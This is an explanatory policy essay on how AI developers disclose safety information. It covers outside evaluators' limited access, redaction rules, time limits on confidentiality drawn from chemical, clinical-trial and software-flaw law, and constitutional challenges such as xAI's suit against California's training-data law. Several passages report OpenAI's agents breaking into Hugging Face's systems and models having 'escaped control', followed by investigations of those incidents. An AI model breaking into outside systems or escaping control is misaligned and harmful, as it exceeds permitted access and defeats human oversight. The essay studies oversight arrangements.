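Critics were more troubled by access than by redactions. Altman had promised employee-like access, and Mowshowitz thinks the agreements plainly fall short of that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, points out in WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal chat, and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment"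 doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI in many cases approves the individual members of the research teams. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.)

### When readers cannot interpret silence

The right to talk about deletions seems important even when compared with the right to publish, as some invented figures illustrate. Suppose evaluators write 100 reports. Twenty contain a damaging finding, and the company gets the finding removed from ten of those by calling it confidential. Of the other 80 reports, 32 lose some harmless commercial detail.

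If evaluators are not allowed to mention deletions, readers see 90 reports without a damaging finding, including ten from which one was deleted. Readers then have reason to suspect every clean report, because each has a 10 in 90, or 11%, chance of being one of those ten.

If evaluators may disclose only that the company deleted something, readers can trust the 48 clean reports with no deletions. They have reason to doubt the other 42, because ten of them (24%) omit a damaging finding. Most of the companies behind those 42 reports removed nothing important, but they cannot prove it.

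If evaluators may also say whether a deletion affects their conclusions, readers can tell the ten from the 32. This rule helps an honest company as much as it helps the public. It also makes companies less tempted to delete a bad finding, since readers would learn that something important was missing. The rule depends on the evaluator being honest and able to explain a deletion's effect without revealing the secret, which will sometimes be difficult.

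Under Apollo's terms, it may publish what an OpenAI employee says in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This restriction is defensible because employees can be mistaken. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo can say so.

But evaluators cannot flag the omission of something they were never told, whatever the rules for the report. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with that employee. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to talk to more people. An employee with a complaint about her managers may still prefer to keep it to herself, and the published report would not show that she had one.

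### Evaluators who need to be invited back

After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, METR and Redwood investigated at OpenAI's offices. They planned to spend two days there but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after noticing gaps in the earlier data. If they had missed those gaps, or if OpenAI had refused a third visit, their report would have relied on incomplete records.

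METR and Redwood said they had edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report in response to OpenAI's comments. They said that, apart from OpenAI's redactions of non-public information, nothing important to their conclusions had been removed. To their credit, they also admitted that worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced what they wrote, edited and redacted. A company can therefore soften a report without requesting any deletions, because the evaluator already knows that a harsh report might hinder the next investigation.

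Money is the more familiar source of pressure on evaluators. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that METR takes no funding from AI companies and relies on donations and public money, while critics compare private evaluators with accounting firms that have conflicts of interest. The comparison fits Accenture better than METR. Accenture is a consultancy that helps businesses adopt AI, and its subsidiary Faculty will evaluate Anthropic's models. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Anthropic will pay for the evaluation while saying that pooled or government funding would be better.

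A developer that chooses its own evaluator can distort the results even if every candidate is honest and unpaid. Suppose four competent evaluators would put the chance of a serious failure at 1%, 2%, 4% and 5%, an average of 3%. If the developer can guess who would give the lowest estimate and chooses that evaluator, the public hears only the 1% figure.

The developer can also decide what outside evaluators examine. METR's first alignment assessment at OpenAI will cover one training run, although the largest of its kind, and OpenAI acknowledged that the scope was narrower than METR had proposed. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Its work may well make the models safer, but it is closer to consultancy than to public scrutiny.

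### Changing the terms

A contractual right to publish conclusions is the easiest remedy, and Anthropic's terms with METR show that a developer can accept one. To be useful, the right should also let the evaluator publish its reasons, the limits on its access and the effect of any deletions. But METR could lose its access when the agreement ends, and a contract can't easily force a company to renew its agreement with a critic.

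Another remedy is to let a neutral person rule on disputed deletions. At present METR can say that Anthropic deleted something without good reason, but it cannot restore the passage. The two sides could agree in advance on a referee, perhaps a retired judge with a technical adviser, who would read the passage in confidence and decide whether it falls within the agreed categories. This would be far less work than the EPA's chemical reviews, since there are only a few such reports a year. The referee could also leak the secret, but that seems to add little risk when six evaluators already know it.

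A referee would not help when an evaluator softens a finding before anyone asks, or when the developer never hands over the records. Those problems come from the developer's power to choose which evaluators to admit and invite back, so the remedy has to take away some of that power. A public body could appoint evaluators from an approved list and pay them out of a levy on all large developers. The developer could object to an evaluator over a conflict of interest, but not over her opinions.

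Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, and concedes that the parallel is imperfect. It is weakest here, because a bank can neither choose nor dismiss its examiners. But examiners normally report in confidence to a regulator that can order changes, whereas METR has no authority over Anthropic and relies on publishing what it finds. If governments copied only the way bank examiners are appointed, they might replace evaluators like METR with ones who cannot publish their findings.

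A public body that appoints evaluators might also choose people who know less than METR, which learned what to ask by working with developers for years, or be slow to choose anyone. Appointment would also need legislation, because a developer has no obligation to give access to evaluators it didn't choose. The existing way to get a company's records without its cooperation is to sue. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A court can compel a company to produce documents, but California sued only after the models had escaped control.

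## Time limits on confidentiality and delayed publication

An evaluator inside a company may learn of a danger long before the public does. This matters more the longer the public has to wait, so a disclosure rule has to specify when people will be told, as well as what and by whom.

A sunset ends the protection of an existing secret on a fixed date unless the company justifies it again. American chemical law now has one. A permitted delay postpones the first publication of something the company must eventually publish, and the rules on clinical trials allow such delays. An embargo keeps a fault secret while somebody repairs it. People who find flaws in software have used embargoes for decades.

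### The ten-year limit on chemical secrets

Before 2016, most confidentiality claims under TSCA had no end date. A company could set an expiry date for its claim, but if it didn't, the EPA kept the information secret until the agency's lawyers ruled otherwise. According to Earthjustice's *Petition for rulemaking to establish time limits for confidentiality claims* (2014), written for five environmental, health and labour groups, the names of nearly 17,000 of the 84,000 chemicals on the EPA's inventory were secret. In 1982, about 2,000 of 60,000 were secret.

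Earthjustice pointed out that some of these claims had never been valid, while others had once been valid but were no longer justified because the market had changed. The EPA could find either kind only by challenging claims one at a time. With a time limit, the agency can identify many of them with less work, because a company that no longer cares about a secret will usually not bother to renew its claim.

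Congress adopted a ten-year limit in 2016, and the first claims reached it on 22 June 2026. EPA's *Expiration and Extension of Confidential Business Information (CBI) Claims* (2026) sets out the procedure. If the dye factory had claimed confidentiality for its amine in September 2016, the claim would expire in September 2026. The EPA must warn the company at least 60 days before the claim expires, and does so through its electronic filing system, a public list or both. The company then has until 30 days before the expiry date to request an extension and explain why it still needs one. If the EPA agrees, the information stays confidential for up to ten more years, and the statute doesn't limit the number of extensions. If the company misses the deadline, the EPA may publish the information without notifying it again.

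For most information, the ten years run from the day the company submitted it. A chemical's name has a single expiry date, set by the first claim for that name that the EPA approved under the 2016 law. If a second company claimed the same name in 2023, its protection could end after three years. This seems right, since otherwise each new claim would start another ten years and the name might never become public.

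When a confidentiality claim for a chemical's identity expires, the chemical moves to the public part of the inventory, and no company can claim its identity as confidential after that (Heyboer 2026, *You Snooze, You Might Lose*). The EPA therefore lets any company with an interest in the secret request an extension, including an importer or a manufacturer that only uses the chemical. The time limit doesn't apply to claims that never needed substantiation, such as those for sales information and exact production volumes.

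The EPA must review every extension request, whereas it reviews only a quarter of most new claims. But EPA's *TSCA CBI Claim Expiration and Extension Requests* (2026), a set of slides for companies, describes a shortcut that weakens the review. A company that wants to keep anything other than a chemical's name secret can ask the agency to rely on the explanation in its original filing, which the company then can't update. A renewal is mainly supposed to establish that competitors haven't caught up since that filing. An explanation written in 2016 can hardly show this, even if it shows that a competitor could have used the information then.

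### How many claims lapsed?

The EPA released its first list of expiring confidentiality claims in late April 2026. National Law Review's *Are Your TSCA Confidentiality Claims Expiring Soon?* (2026) counts 293 claims due to expire by the end of July, while another law-firm alert, *EPA Releases First List of CBI Claims Scheduled to Expire* (2026), counts 294. The law firm Steptoe reports that the EPA expects several thousand submissions to be affected by the end of 2027. One large group comes from a reporting exercise that began in August 2017.

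The number of companies that renewed their claims is harder to determine. According to Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid Year Update* (2026), the EPA posts monthly lists of the submissions, chemical names and companies with expiring claims, but these lists don't show how many claims were later renewed or lapsed. For chemical names, an outsider could find out by comparing successive editions of the inventory, which the EPA publishes about every six months. A name with a later expiry date has been renewed, and one that has moved to the public part has lapsed or lost its protection in a review.

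A claim can lapse because the company no longer values the secret, or because the employee who filed it left and the EPA's message went to an address no longer in use, so even a high lapse rate would need careful interpretation. Companies told the agency they were worried about lost contacts and poor records. The public list and the 60 days' notice reduce that risk, but a small company that has changed hands twice since 2016 may still lose a secret it would have paid to keep.

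But if the EPA sends its notice late or takes too long to decide a request, it will not release the information until it has caught up. If companies renewed all 293 claims on the first list, which covers about 40 days, the EPA would have to decide about 220 claims a month. In the six months to April 2025 it decided about 80 confidentiality cases a month, although the comparison is rough because a case can contain several claims. Unless the agency gets faster, some information will stay secret for more than ten years only because the EPA has not yet decided the request.

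### Clinical trial results that may wait

An expiry date on confidentiality would be of little use to a patient choosing a medicine this year. For clinical trials, American law instead sets a deadline for first publication. A 2007 statute generally requires a trial's sponsor, the company or university responsible for it, to post summary results on the public website ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of the last measurement of the trial's main outcome.

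A company seeking approval for the product, or for a new use of it, can get more time by filing a certificate of delay before the year is up. It must then post the results within 30 days after the FDA approves the product or otherwise finishes its review, and no later than two years after filing the certificate. A company that files on the last day can therefore wait about three years after the main measurements to post the results.

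The certificate is easier to administer than a trade secrecy claim because the company only has to certify that it is seeking approval. It doesn't have to predict what a rival would do with the results, and no official has to judge that prediction. The reason for secrecy is also strongest while approval is being sought, because rivals could learn from the results which line of research is working before the company has anything to sell.

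Many sponsors of clinical trials have missed the legal deadline for reporting results. *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) examined 4,209 trials that were due to report. Sponsors had posted results on time for 41% of them and at any time for 64%. The median time to report was 424 days, 59 days past the one-year deadline.

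Commercial secrecy can't explain most of the late reporting. Companies' odds of reporting on time were about three times those of sponsors outside industry and the American government, such as universities, which usually have less to fear from competitors. Universities presumably had fewer staff to do the paperwork, and they were under little pressure to hurry. The FDA can seek fines of more than $10,000 a day, but it didn't send its first formal notice of noncompliance until April 2021, more than 13 years after Congress passed the law.

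The European Union at first allowed much longer delays. When its new trials database opened in January 2022, sponsors could postpone publishing some documents for up to seven years after a trial ended. The European Medicines Agency removed most of these deferrals in rules that took effect in June 2024. It now publishes fewer kinds of document, but earlier, and sponsors protect secrets mainly through redaction. Most patients should benefit, because someone deciding whether to join a trial can use a redacted protocol now but would get little help from a complete one in seven years.

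### Ninety days to repair a flaw

Software embargoes exist because a flaw is most dangerous between the day attackers learn of it and the day users install the fix. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, made 90 days the best-known limit. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates reports of such flaws, normally waits 45 days before publishing.

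When a researcher at Google's Project Zero finds a software flaw, the team tells the software's maker privately and gives it 90 days to release a fix. If the maker meets the deadline, Project Zero generally gives users another 30 days to install the fix before publishing the technical details. If the maker misses it, the team publishes anyway, although it can allow a short extension when a fix is nearly ready. The team shortens the deadline to seven days if attackers are already using the flaw, because secrecy then mainly protects the attackers.

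Most makers meet the deadline. *A walk through Project Zero metrics* (Schoen, 2022) reports that the team disclosed 376 flaws under the 90-day limit from 2019 to 2021, and makers repaired 351 of them. The average repair took 52 days in 2021, down from about 80 days three years earlier. These figures come from Google and include no comparison group, so they can't show how long the same companies would have taken without a deadline.

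*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) provides better evidence. It compared how quickly software makers fixed flaws before and after the flaws became public. At any given moment, a maker that had not yet fixed a flaw was nearly two and a half times as likely to do so once the flaw was public. Part of the difference might arise because people publish more urgent flaws sooner, but the result is consistent with companies working faster when their customers can see the problem.

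This evidence concerns actual publication, whereas an embargo works mainly through the threat of publication. The threat is credible only if the researcher sometimes publishes before a repair is available, which exposes users. Project Zero accepts that risk in a few cases to get faster repairs in the rest. A researcher who always waited for the repair would avoid exposing users, but companies would soon learn that they could take as long as they liked.

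In 2025 Project Zero also began a trial in which, within a week of reporting a flaw, it announces the affected company and product and the date the deadline expires. It gives no technical details. The announcement lets customers prepare, while attackers learn little more than that a complicated product has a bug.

### A model of how long to wait

Each of these time limits balances the value of secrecy against the harm of keeping people uninformed. Secrecy usually becomes less valuable over time, as rivals make the same discovery or move on to something else, while the harm accumulates because people keep making decisions without the facts. A delay should therefore end when another month of it would do as much harm as good.

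Let B be the value of secrecy in the first month and H the harm done by each month of ignorance. Suppose that the monthly value falls exponentially, with a catch-up time of τ months, so that after t months it is

B × e^(−t/τ).

Setting this equal to H gives the best delay,

t* = τ × ln(B/H).

If H is larger than B the result is negative, and the company should publish at once.

For AI, a reasonable value of τ is four months, because Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the field, estimated in May 2026 that open models were about that far behind the best ones. All the other figures here are invented. Suppose secrecy is worth $5 million in the first month and ignorance costs $1 million every month. The best delay is then

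4 × ln 5 = 6.4 months.

For a chemical with the same values of B and H but a catch-up time of six years, it is

72 × ln 5 = 116 months,

or a little under ten years. The table shows the total value of secrecy minus the total harm if a single time limit applied to both.

| Published after | AI secret (τ = 4 months) | Chemical secret (τ = 72 months) |
|---|---|---|
| 6.4 months | +$9.6 million | +$24 million |
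| 10 years | −$100 million | +$172 million |

A ten-year limit works almost perfectly for this chemical but very badly for the AI secret, which loses most of its value within the first year while the harm continues for another nine. A six-month limit would be too short for the chemical company, which would lose most of its secret's value.

Misjudging the harm also matters more when the catch-up time is longer. If H is really $2 million, the best delay is 2.8 months shorter for the AI secret and more than four years shorter for the chemical. Regulators of AI can therefore set a time limit with less precise knowledge of the harm, as long as the limit is short.

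Epoch's estimate is only a proxy for τ because it compares what models can do. A rival may match a model's abilities without discovering how its developer trained it, so a particular training method could stay valuable for longer than four months. But the value of hiding a model's existence mostly disappears on the day of release.

The model also adds up dollars regardless of whose they are. Some of the company's gain from secrecy is a loss to its rivals, so counting all of it in B favours delay. And the well owner in West Deptford could fairly object to any calculation in which a large enough profit for Solvay justifies withholding the information from her. Ten years may suit the name of a chemical that stays inside a factory, but Solvay's compounds were in use at West Deptford for only about that long, so under a ten-year limit the neighbours would have learned what they were drinking just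 as the company stopped using it. In the model, contaminated water means a much larger H and possibly no delay. TSCA partly reflects this by making health studies public from the start.

### How late AI developers have been

Developers often published safety reports late when publication was voluntary. The table gives three examples from 2025.

| System | Released | Safety report or model card |
|---|---|---|
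| OpenAI's deep research | 2 February | 25 February |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March | Mid-April |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July | 20 August |

These delays are short by the standards of chemical law, but the catch-up time is short too. The six-week wait for Grok 4's model card was more than a third of the four-month catch-up time. Competition can't justify such a wait, because rivals could use the model from the day it went on sale. Customers deciding whether to adopt the model needed the card most, and many of them had decided before it was published.

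Google had a better excuse for delaying its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called an experimental release and was still changing. A report on an unfinished model may be wrong within weeks. But the public was already using the model, and Google could have published what it knew on release day and corrected it later. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish their report by the day they release a new frontier model, so this excuse no longer applies to models the law covers.

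Developers also delay research papers. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Six months is close to the best delay in the model, but only by coincidence, since most of the model's figures are invented. That delay seems reasonable for a paper about a cheaper way to train AI systems, because the public loses little by waiting. It would be much too long for a paper showing that a common safeguard doesn't work, because rivals gain less from such a paper and their customers are in danger until those rivals read it.

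The waits have been longer when something has gone wrong. Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details about the design of its technology. OpenAI told its staff that April, but the public found out only in July 2024, when the New York Times reported it. According to the newspaper, executives decided not to announce the break-in because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners, and did not tell the FBI because they believed he was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. That belief may have been right, but nobody outside the company could check it for 15 months, and anyone judging how well OpenAI protected its models in that time did so without knowing about the break-in.

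OpenAI also knew about a 2026 intrusion into a portal of Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people, before it told the government. Such a delay is harder to defend than late publication, because a confidential report to an agency gives nothing to rivals or attackers, and the people who run a system cannot look for damage or close the way in until they know about the intrusion. A company may need time to find out what happened, but it can send a short warning first and the details later. California's deadlines for reporting critical safety incidents, 15 days or 24 hours depending on the danger, leave room for this.

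### Good reasons to wait

Checking a report before publication takes time but can improve it. METR's questions about the 2025 sabotage report, for example, led Anthropic to find a mistake and revise the text before publishing it. Publishing a false alarm can also do harm, for example if a hospital switches off a tool that was working.

Fairness can also require some delay. The EPA gives a company 30 days' notice before it publishes information from a rejected confidentiality claim, with good reason, because a company that wins in court after publication can't make the information secret again. An AI developer accused of hiding a failure that did not happen needs a similar chance to answer before publication.

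The best reason to delay publication is to allow time for a repair, because the delay then protects the people at risk. This reason applies less well to AI than to ordinary software. Programmers can often fix faulty code, and users can install the fix. An AI developer that learns of a way around its model's safeguards may be able to make the method less reliable but not eliminate it, and other companies' models may have the same weakness. People who have downloaded an open model can keep using the old version indefinitely. An embargo therefore needs an end date, because one that lasted until the fault was gone might never end.

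None of these reasons supports complete silence in the meantime. Project Zero's early announcements show that a researcher can reveal the existence of a flaw months before its details. A developer could likewise announce that it has found a serious weakness in a named model, and say which uses people should avoid and when it will publish more. It could mark the warning as provisional if it hasn't finished checking.

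A warning about a model's failure loses value quickly because developers replace their models so often. In a hypothetical case, a model is used for eight months by the same number of customers each month, and its developer takes six months to publish a failure it knew about on the day of release. Three quarters of the use will have taken place before anyone is warned. Engineers can still learn from the report, but most users will already have taken the risk it describes.

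A deadline should run from the day the developer learns of the problem. If it runs from the end of an investigation, the developer can postpone it by investigating slowly. When the EPA falls behind on a confidentiality renewal, the information stays secret. This protects a company from losing its secret through an official's mistake, but it also gives the company no reason to want a faster agency. By contrast, a researcher who reports a software flaw publishes it if the software maker misses the deadline to fix it. Publication at the deadline is usually better for risks from AI models, because the developer controls how quickly the work gets done, but details that would help an attacker should be exempt.

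## Property and free-speech limits on forced disclosure

In the United States, a company can challenge a disclosure law, including one that sets a publication deadline, by arguing that the state is unconstitutionally taking its property without paying for it or forcing it to speak. European companies can make weaker versions of both arguments.

### Why publishing a secret can be a taking

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. The rule was made for land, and it fits trade secrets awkwardly because a state that publishes a company's formula acquires nothing it can use or sell. But publication ends the company's power to keep others from using the formula, and that power is most of what owning a trade secret means.

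American courts recognise two kinds of taking. If the government seizes or occupies property, it commits a "per se" taking and must pay however good its reasons are. If it only regulates the property, courts ask whether the rule goes so far that it amounts to a taking. They weigh three factors, from a 1978 case about an office tower that the owner of New York's Grand Central Terminal wanted to build above it:

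1. how much economic harm the rule does to the owner;
2. the character of the government's action, including its public purpose;
3. whether the rule upsets reasonable expectations that the owner relied on when investing.

There is no set formula for weighing the factors, so the outcome is hard to predict. In the most instructive case on trade secrets, the court relied almost entirely on the third factor.

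### Monsanto's three periods

Monsanto, a chemical company, had spent more than $23.6 million on the health, safety and environmental studies it gave the government to get its pesticides registered. In 1978 Congress changed the pesticide law to let the EPA show such studies to the public and use them to assess rivals' products. Monsanto sued. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court agreed that the studies could be property under the Fifth Amendment, but treated them differently depending on when Monsanto had submitted them.

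| Date of submission | What the law then said about secrecy | Would disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | It made no promise | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | The EPA had to protect data that the company marked as trade secrets | Yes |
| From 1 October 1978 | The EPA could disclose health and safety data | No |

Companies that submitted studies after September 1978 knew they could either accept disclosure and get a registration, or keep the study secret and do without one. Before October 1972 the government had neither said that the EPA would publish studies nor promised that it wouldn't, and the Court thought a company in such a heavily regulated business should have seen the possibility. Justice O'Connor disagreed about this period because she thought Monsanto had good reason to expect secrecy even then. The government had given an explicit guarantee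 only between October 1972 and September 1978, so only disclosures that broke that guarantee required payment.

The Court was protecting companies' reliance on the government's promise of confidentiality, so two rat studies that were equally expensive and equally useful to a rival could get opposite treatment because one reached the EPA a month later. The danger of the pesticide did not affect the result.

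Monsanto could not stop publication even for the middle period, because the Court held that disclosure served a public use and that the company should ask for compensation afterwards. A government willing to pay can therefore usually publish, which limits the property argument.

### Cigarette ingredients

*Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002) shows that a company can have a case even without an official promise of secrecy, although *Monsanto* could be read to require one. A 1996 Massachusetts law required tobacco companies to give the state a list of the ingredients added to each brand, in order of amount. The state could publish a list if it found that doing so could reduce risks to public health. The state had never promised to keep the lists secret.

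A federal appeals court nevertheless ruled for the companies, although a majority of the judges did not join all the reasoning in the lead opinion. According to that opinion, the companies could reasonably expect secrecy because the law had long protected trade secrets, and publication would make the brands much easier to copy. The opinion gave little weight to a benefit that the state had described only as possible. xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) quotes the opinion as saying that a state destroying valuable secrets should have to show "more than a possible beneficial effect".

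The judges also had to explain why Massachusetts couldn't make disclosure a condition of selling cigarettes, as Congress had made it a condition of registering pesticides. The lead opinion treated registration as a valuable government benefit that Monsanto had sought, whereas the tobacco companies wanted only to go on selling a lawful product. This distinction is weaker than it looks, because Monsanto also wanted registration so that it could sell a product.

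The Supreme Court returned to the point in *Horne* (2015), a case about a scheme that required growers to hand over part of their raisin crop. It held that permission to sell raisins was not a special benefit for which the government could demand property. It distinguished *Monsanto* because raisins "are not dangerous pesticides; they are a healthy snack". This distinction supports a state that demands safety information about a hazardous product, but it would give less support to a state that wanted the whole recipe.

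Minnesota had regulated cigarettes more narrowly, by requiring companies to report whether each brand contained detectable amounts of named substances such as arsenic and lead. Smokers could learn about those poisons without companies having to reveal their flavouring.

### Would an AI safety disclosure be a taking?

Suppose that in 2026 a developer builds the pathogen test from the earlier example, and keeping its method secret is worth $2 million. In 2028 a state adopts Hattingh's public-interest override and forces the developer to publish the method.

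The economic harm depends on whether the court compares the loss with the value of the secret or with the value of the model that the test was for. The developer loses all of the secret's value, but if the model is worth $2 billion, that loss is 0.1% of the model's value. Courts have tended to look at the secret itself, which favours the developer. Still, the developer can go on using the test, and a rival that copies it improves its safety checks but not its chatbot.

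The character of the state's action favours the state if readers need the method to judge a catastrophic risk. A state would have a weaker case, much as Massachusetts did, if it could achieve the same thing by having an outside expert check the test.

In 2026 a developer could base an expectation of secrecy on a law that let it redact trade secrets. But a test it began after the override passed would be like Monsanto's studies from 1979, which carried no such expectation. The state's case has a weakness too, because nobody has to register a frontier model, so a court could compare developers with cigarette makers rather than with Monsanto. A state could strengthen its position by offering developers something in exchange for disclosure, such as protection from some lawsuits.

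The takings objection should not apply to the rate at which dangerous requests get past the model's safeguards, because there is no property to take if that rate isn't a trade secret.

### xAI's challenge to California's training-data law

The first major test of these arguments in AI concerns training data. California's AB 2013, signed in September 2024 and in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI offered to Californians to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary must cover twelve topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, their size (ranges are allowed), whether they contain copyrighted or personal material, and whether the developer cleaned them and why. The law applies to models released since January 2022 and, unlike SB 53, has no exception for trade secrets.

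xAI sued on 29 December 2025 and published a short disclosure the next day, which it said revealed no secrets. It feared that California would demand more. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, a page by an advocacy group that supports the law, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had published summaries of their own.

xAI argued that a model is only as good as its data, so developers compete to find sources their rivals have missed. A company training a model on law might use the obvious court websites, while another also found useful material at the Government Publishing Office. If the second company named its source, the first could copy it at once. The size of the data and the way a developer cleans it would give further clues. xAI claimed both kinds of taking, and said that it had begun investing in early 2023, well before legislators introduced the bill in January 2024.

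The per se taking claim was unlikely to succeed. Hattingh knew of no company that had won such a claim over a trade secret. California was not taking possession of anything, and it could argue that disclosure was a condition of doing business in the state, although that argument is weak for models released before the law existed.

xAI's argument about expectations is better for some models than for others. Grok-1 came out in November 2023, before the bill, and Grok-2 in August 2024, when the bill was pending. By the time of Grok-3 and Grok-4, in 2025, the law was on the books. Applying the reasoning in Monsanto, xAI could hardly have expected secrecy for data it collected for Grok-4 after September 2024. Hattingh doubts that it had a reasonable expectation even earlier, because California already required disclosures about products from cookware to pesticides, and no tradition protected summaries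 of AI training data.

On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI's request to suspend California's AI training data law while the case continued. He accepted that xAI could sue, since the state had not ruled out enforcing the law against it, but he found the property claim too abstract. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), xAI admitted in its complaint that many companies use overlapping datasets. It said that the differences mattered, but did not allege that its own datasets were unique or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. The judge did concede that datasets and details about them could "hypothetically" be trade secrets (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, *Trade Secrets 2026*, 2026).

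PTC's claim in Europe failed for the same reason. A company has to say which fact is secret and why it is valuable. This could be difficult for xAI, since describing a secret in a public complaint may reveal it, but American courts can receive such details under seal. The ruling allows xAI to try again with better evidence.

xAI also made an argument that could prove awkward for developers later. It said that buyers care how a model performs, so reports from people who test models are more useful than lists of data, and it complained that AB 2013 doesn't make developers warn the public of dangers. A state could take that as advice. A law requiring developers to publish the results of safety tests would meet both complaints.

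But data can also affect safety. Hattingh points out that knowing the data's sources helps outsiders judge whether someone could have planted harmful material in them. CAIDP argues that removing certain data is probably the best safeguard against misuse for biological and other weapons. AB 2013 requires developers to disclose the purpose of any data cleaning, so a full answer might reveal whether a developer has removed such data.

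### When the state may make a company speak

The First Amendment protects a right to stay silent as well as a right to speak, and it covers statements of fact. A disclosure law is easier or harder to defend depending on which of three tests a court applies.

| Test | Speech it covers | What the state must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Most compelled speech that isn't commercial | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest |
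| *Central Hudson* (1980) | Commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary |
| *Zauderer* (1985) | Purely factual, uncontroversial commercial disclosures | The law is reasonably related to a legitimate interest, and neither unjustified nor unduly burdensome |

xAI asked for strict scrutiny, which laws seldom survive. Judge Bernal thought the disclosures were probably commercial speech, because they give people information about a product they might use. He chose the middle test. In the extracts published in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), he writes that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could learn anything useful from the summaries. A customer might want to know, for example, whether a model had trained on medical data.

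The judge nevertheless saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, because evidence might show that the summaries help consumers little or that California asked for more than it needed. He also rejected, for the time being, xAI's argument that the law was too vague to obey. xAI objected that "dataset" was undefined, but it had used the word throughout its own complaint without difficulty.

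xAI appealed. Its opening brief, filed on 15 May, called the decision "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reports. California answered on 15 July that the disclosures were "classic commercial speech" (MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) quotes the brief). A week later several groups filed in its support. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) compares the summary to an ingredient label and asks for the lenient *Zauderer* test. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a similar argument from a free-speech organisation, which is notable because such organisations often oppose compelled speech.

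The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the case on 18 November. Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reports that the judges seemed sceptical of xAI's position and cited the court's recent rulings upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. Judges' questions are an unreliable guide to their votes, and the court had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. The decision will concern only whether to suspend the law, so the main case may go on for years.

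### Test results, warnings and opinions

Earlier rulings suggest how the speech tests would apply to facts about risk. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit let Berkeley require phone shops to tell buyers that carrying a phone in a pocket might expose them to more radio waves than federal guidelines allow. In 2023 it barred California from requiring a cancer warning for glyphosate, because most regulators did not think the weedkiller caused cancer. In 2024, as LawAI recounts, it applied strict scrutiny and blocked a law that made social media companies report on how they moderate content.

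A test result such as "the model completed 12 of 40 break-in exercises, with five attempts at each" is like the phone notice, because it is a fact about a product and a developer that thinks it misleading can add an explanation. A compulsory label saying that the model could help terrorists kill thousands would be more like the glyphosate warning, because experts disagree about whether that is true and the developer might sincerely believe it is false.

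Safety frameworks are harder to classify. A law that requires a developer to explain how it decides whether a risk is acceptable partly compels it to state opinions, and the developer could cite the social media case to challenge it. But the law in that case pressed companies to take positions on matters such as hate speech, where the state had an obvious interest in changing what they allowed. A safety framework describes, in the developer's own words, how it handles the dangers of its own product, which seems closer to a car maker describing its crash tests than to an editor defending what he prints.

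The commercial speech doctrine justifies disclosure by the needs of customers, but the person with the best moral claim to the information may be a bystander, like the well owner in West Deptford. If a court considered only customers' interests, it might allow a notice about a chatbot's accuracy more readily than one about its help with pathogens. In practice the interests of customers and bystanders overlap, because hospitals and businesses that buy a model also want to know whether it is dangerous. A legislature that cares about bystanders would still be wise to record why customers need the information too.

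### Agencies that may publish what they hold

The property and free-speech arguments both arise when a law orders companies to publish. A government agency that already holds a secret may be able to publish it without compelling the company to speak. Morten (2023) argues in *Publicizing Corporate Secrets* that most major American regulators have this power but wrongly believe they don't.

In one example from 1941, FDA inspectors found deadly contamination in sulfathiazole, an early antibacterial drug made by the Winthrop Chemical Company. Winthrop had put the tablet-making machines for two drugs side by side, which made it easy to mix up the drugs. It tried to keep its manufacturing process secret and misled the agency and its customers. The FDA described the process in a press release anyway. The scandal led to industry-wide manufacturing controls, so patients taking other companies' drugs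 also benefited from the disclosure.

Morten argues that an exemption from freedom of information law usually allows an agency to withhold a document but doesn't require it to. Other statutes forbid officials to release trade secrets without legal authority, but Morten thinks the laws governing most agencies supply that authority. The Takings Clause may make publication expensive, as in Monsanto, but doesn't forbid it. On this reading, the EPA, the FDA and the aviation regulator can all publish at least some genuine trade secrets.

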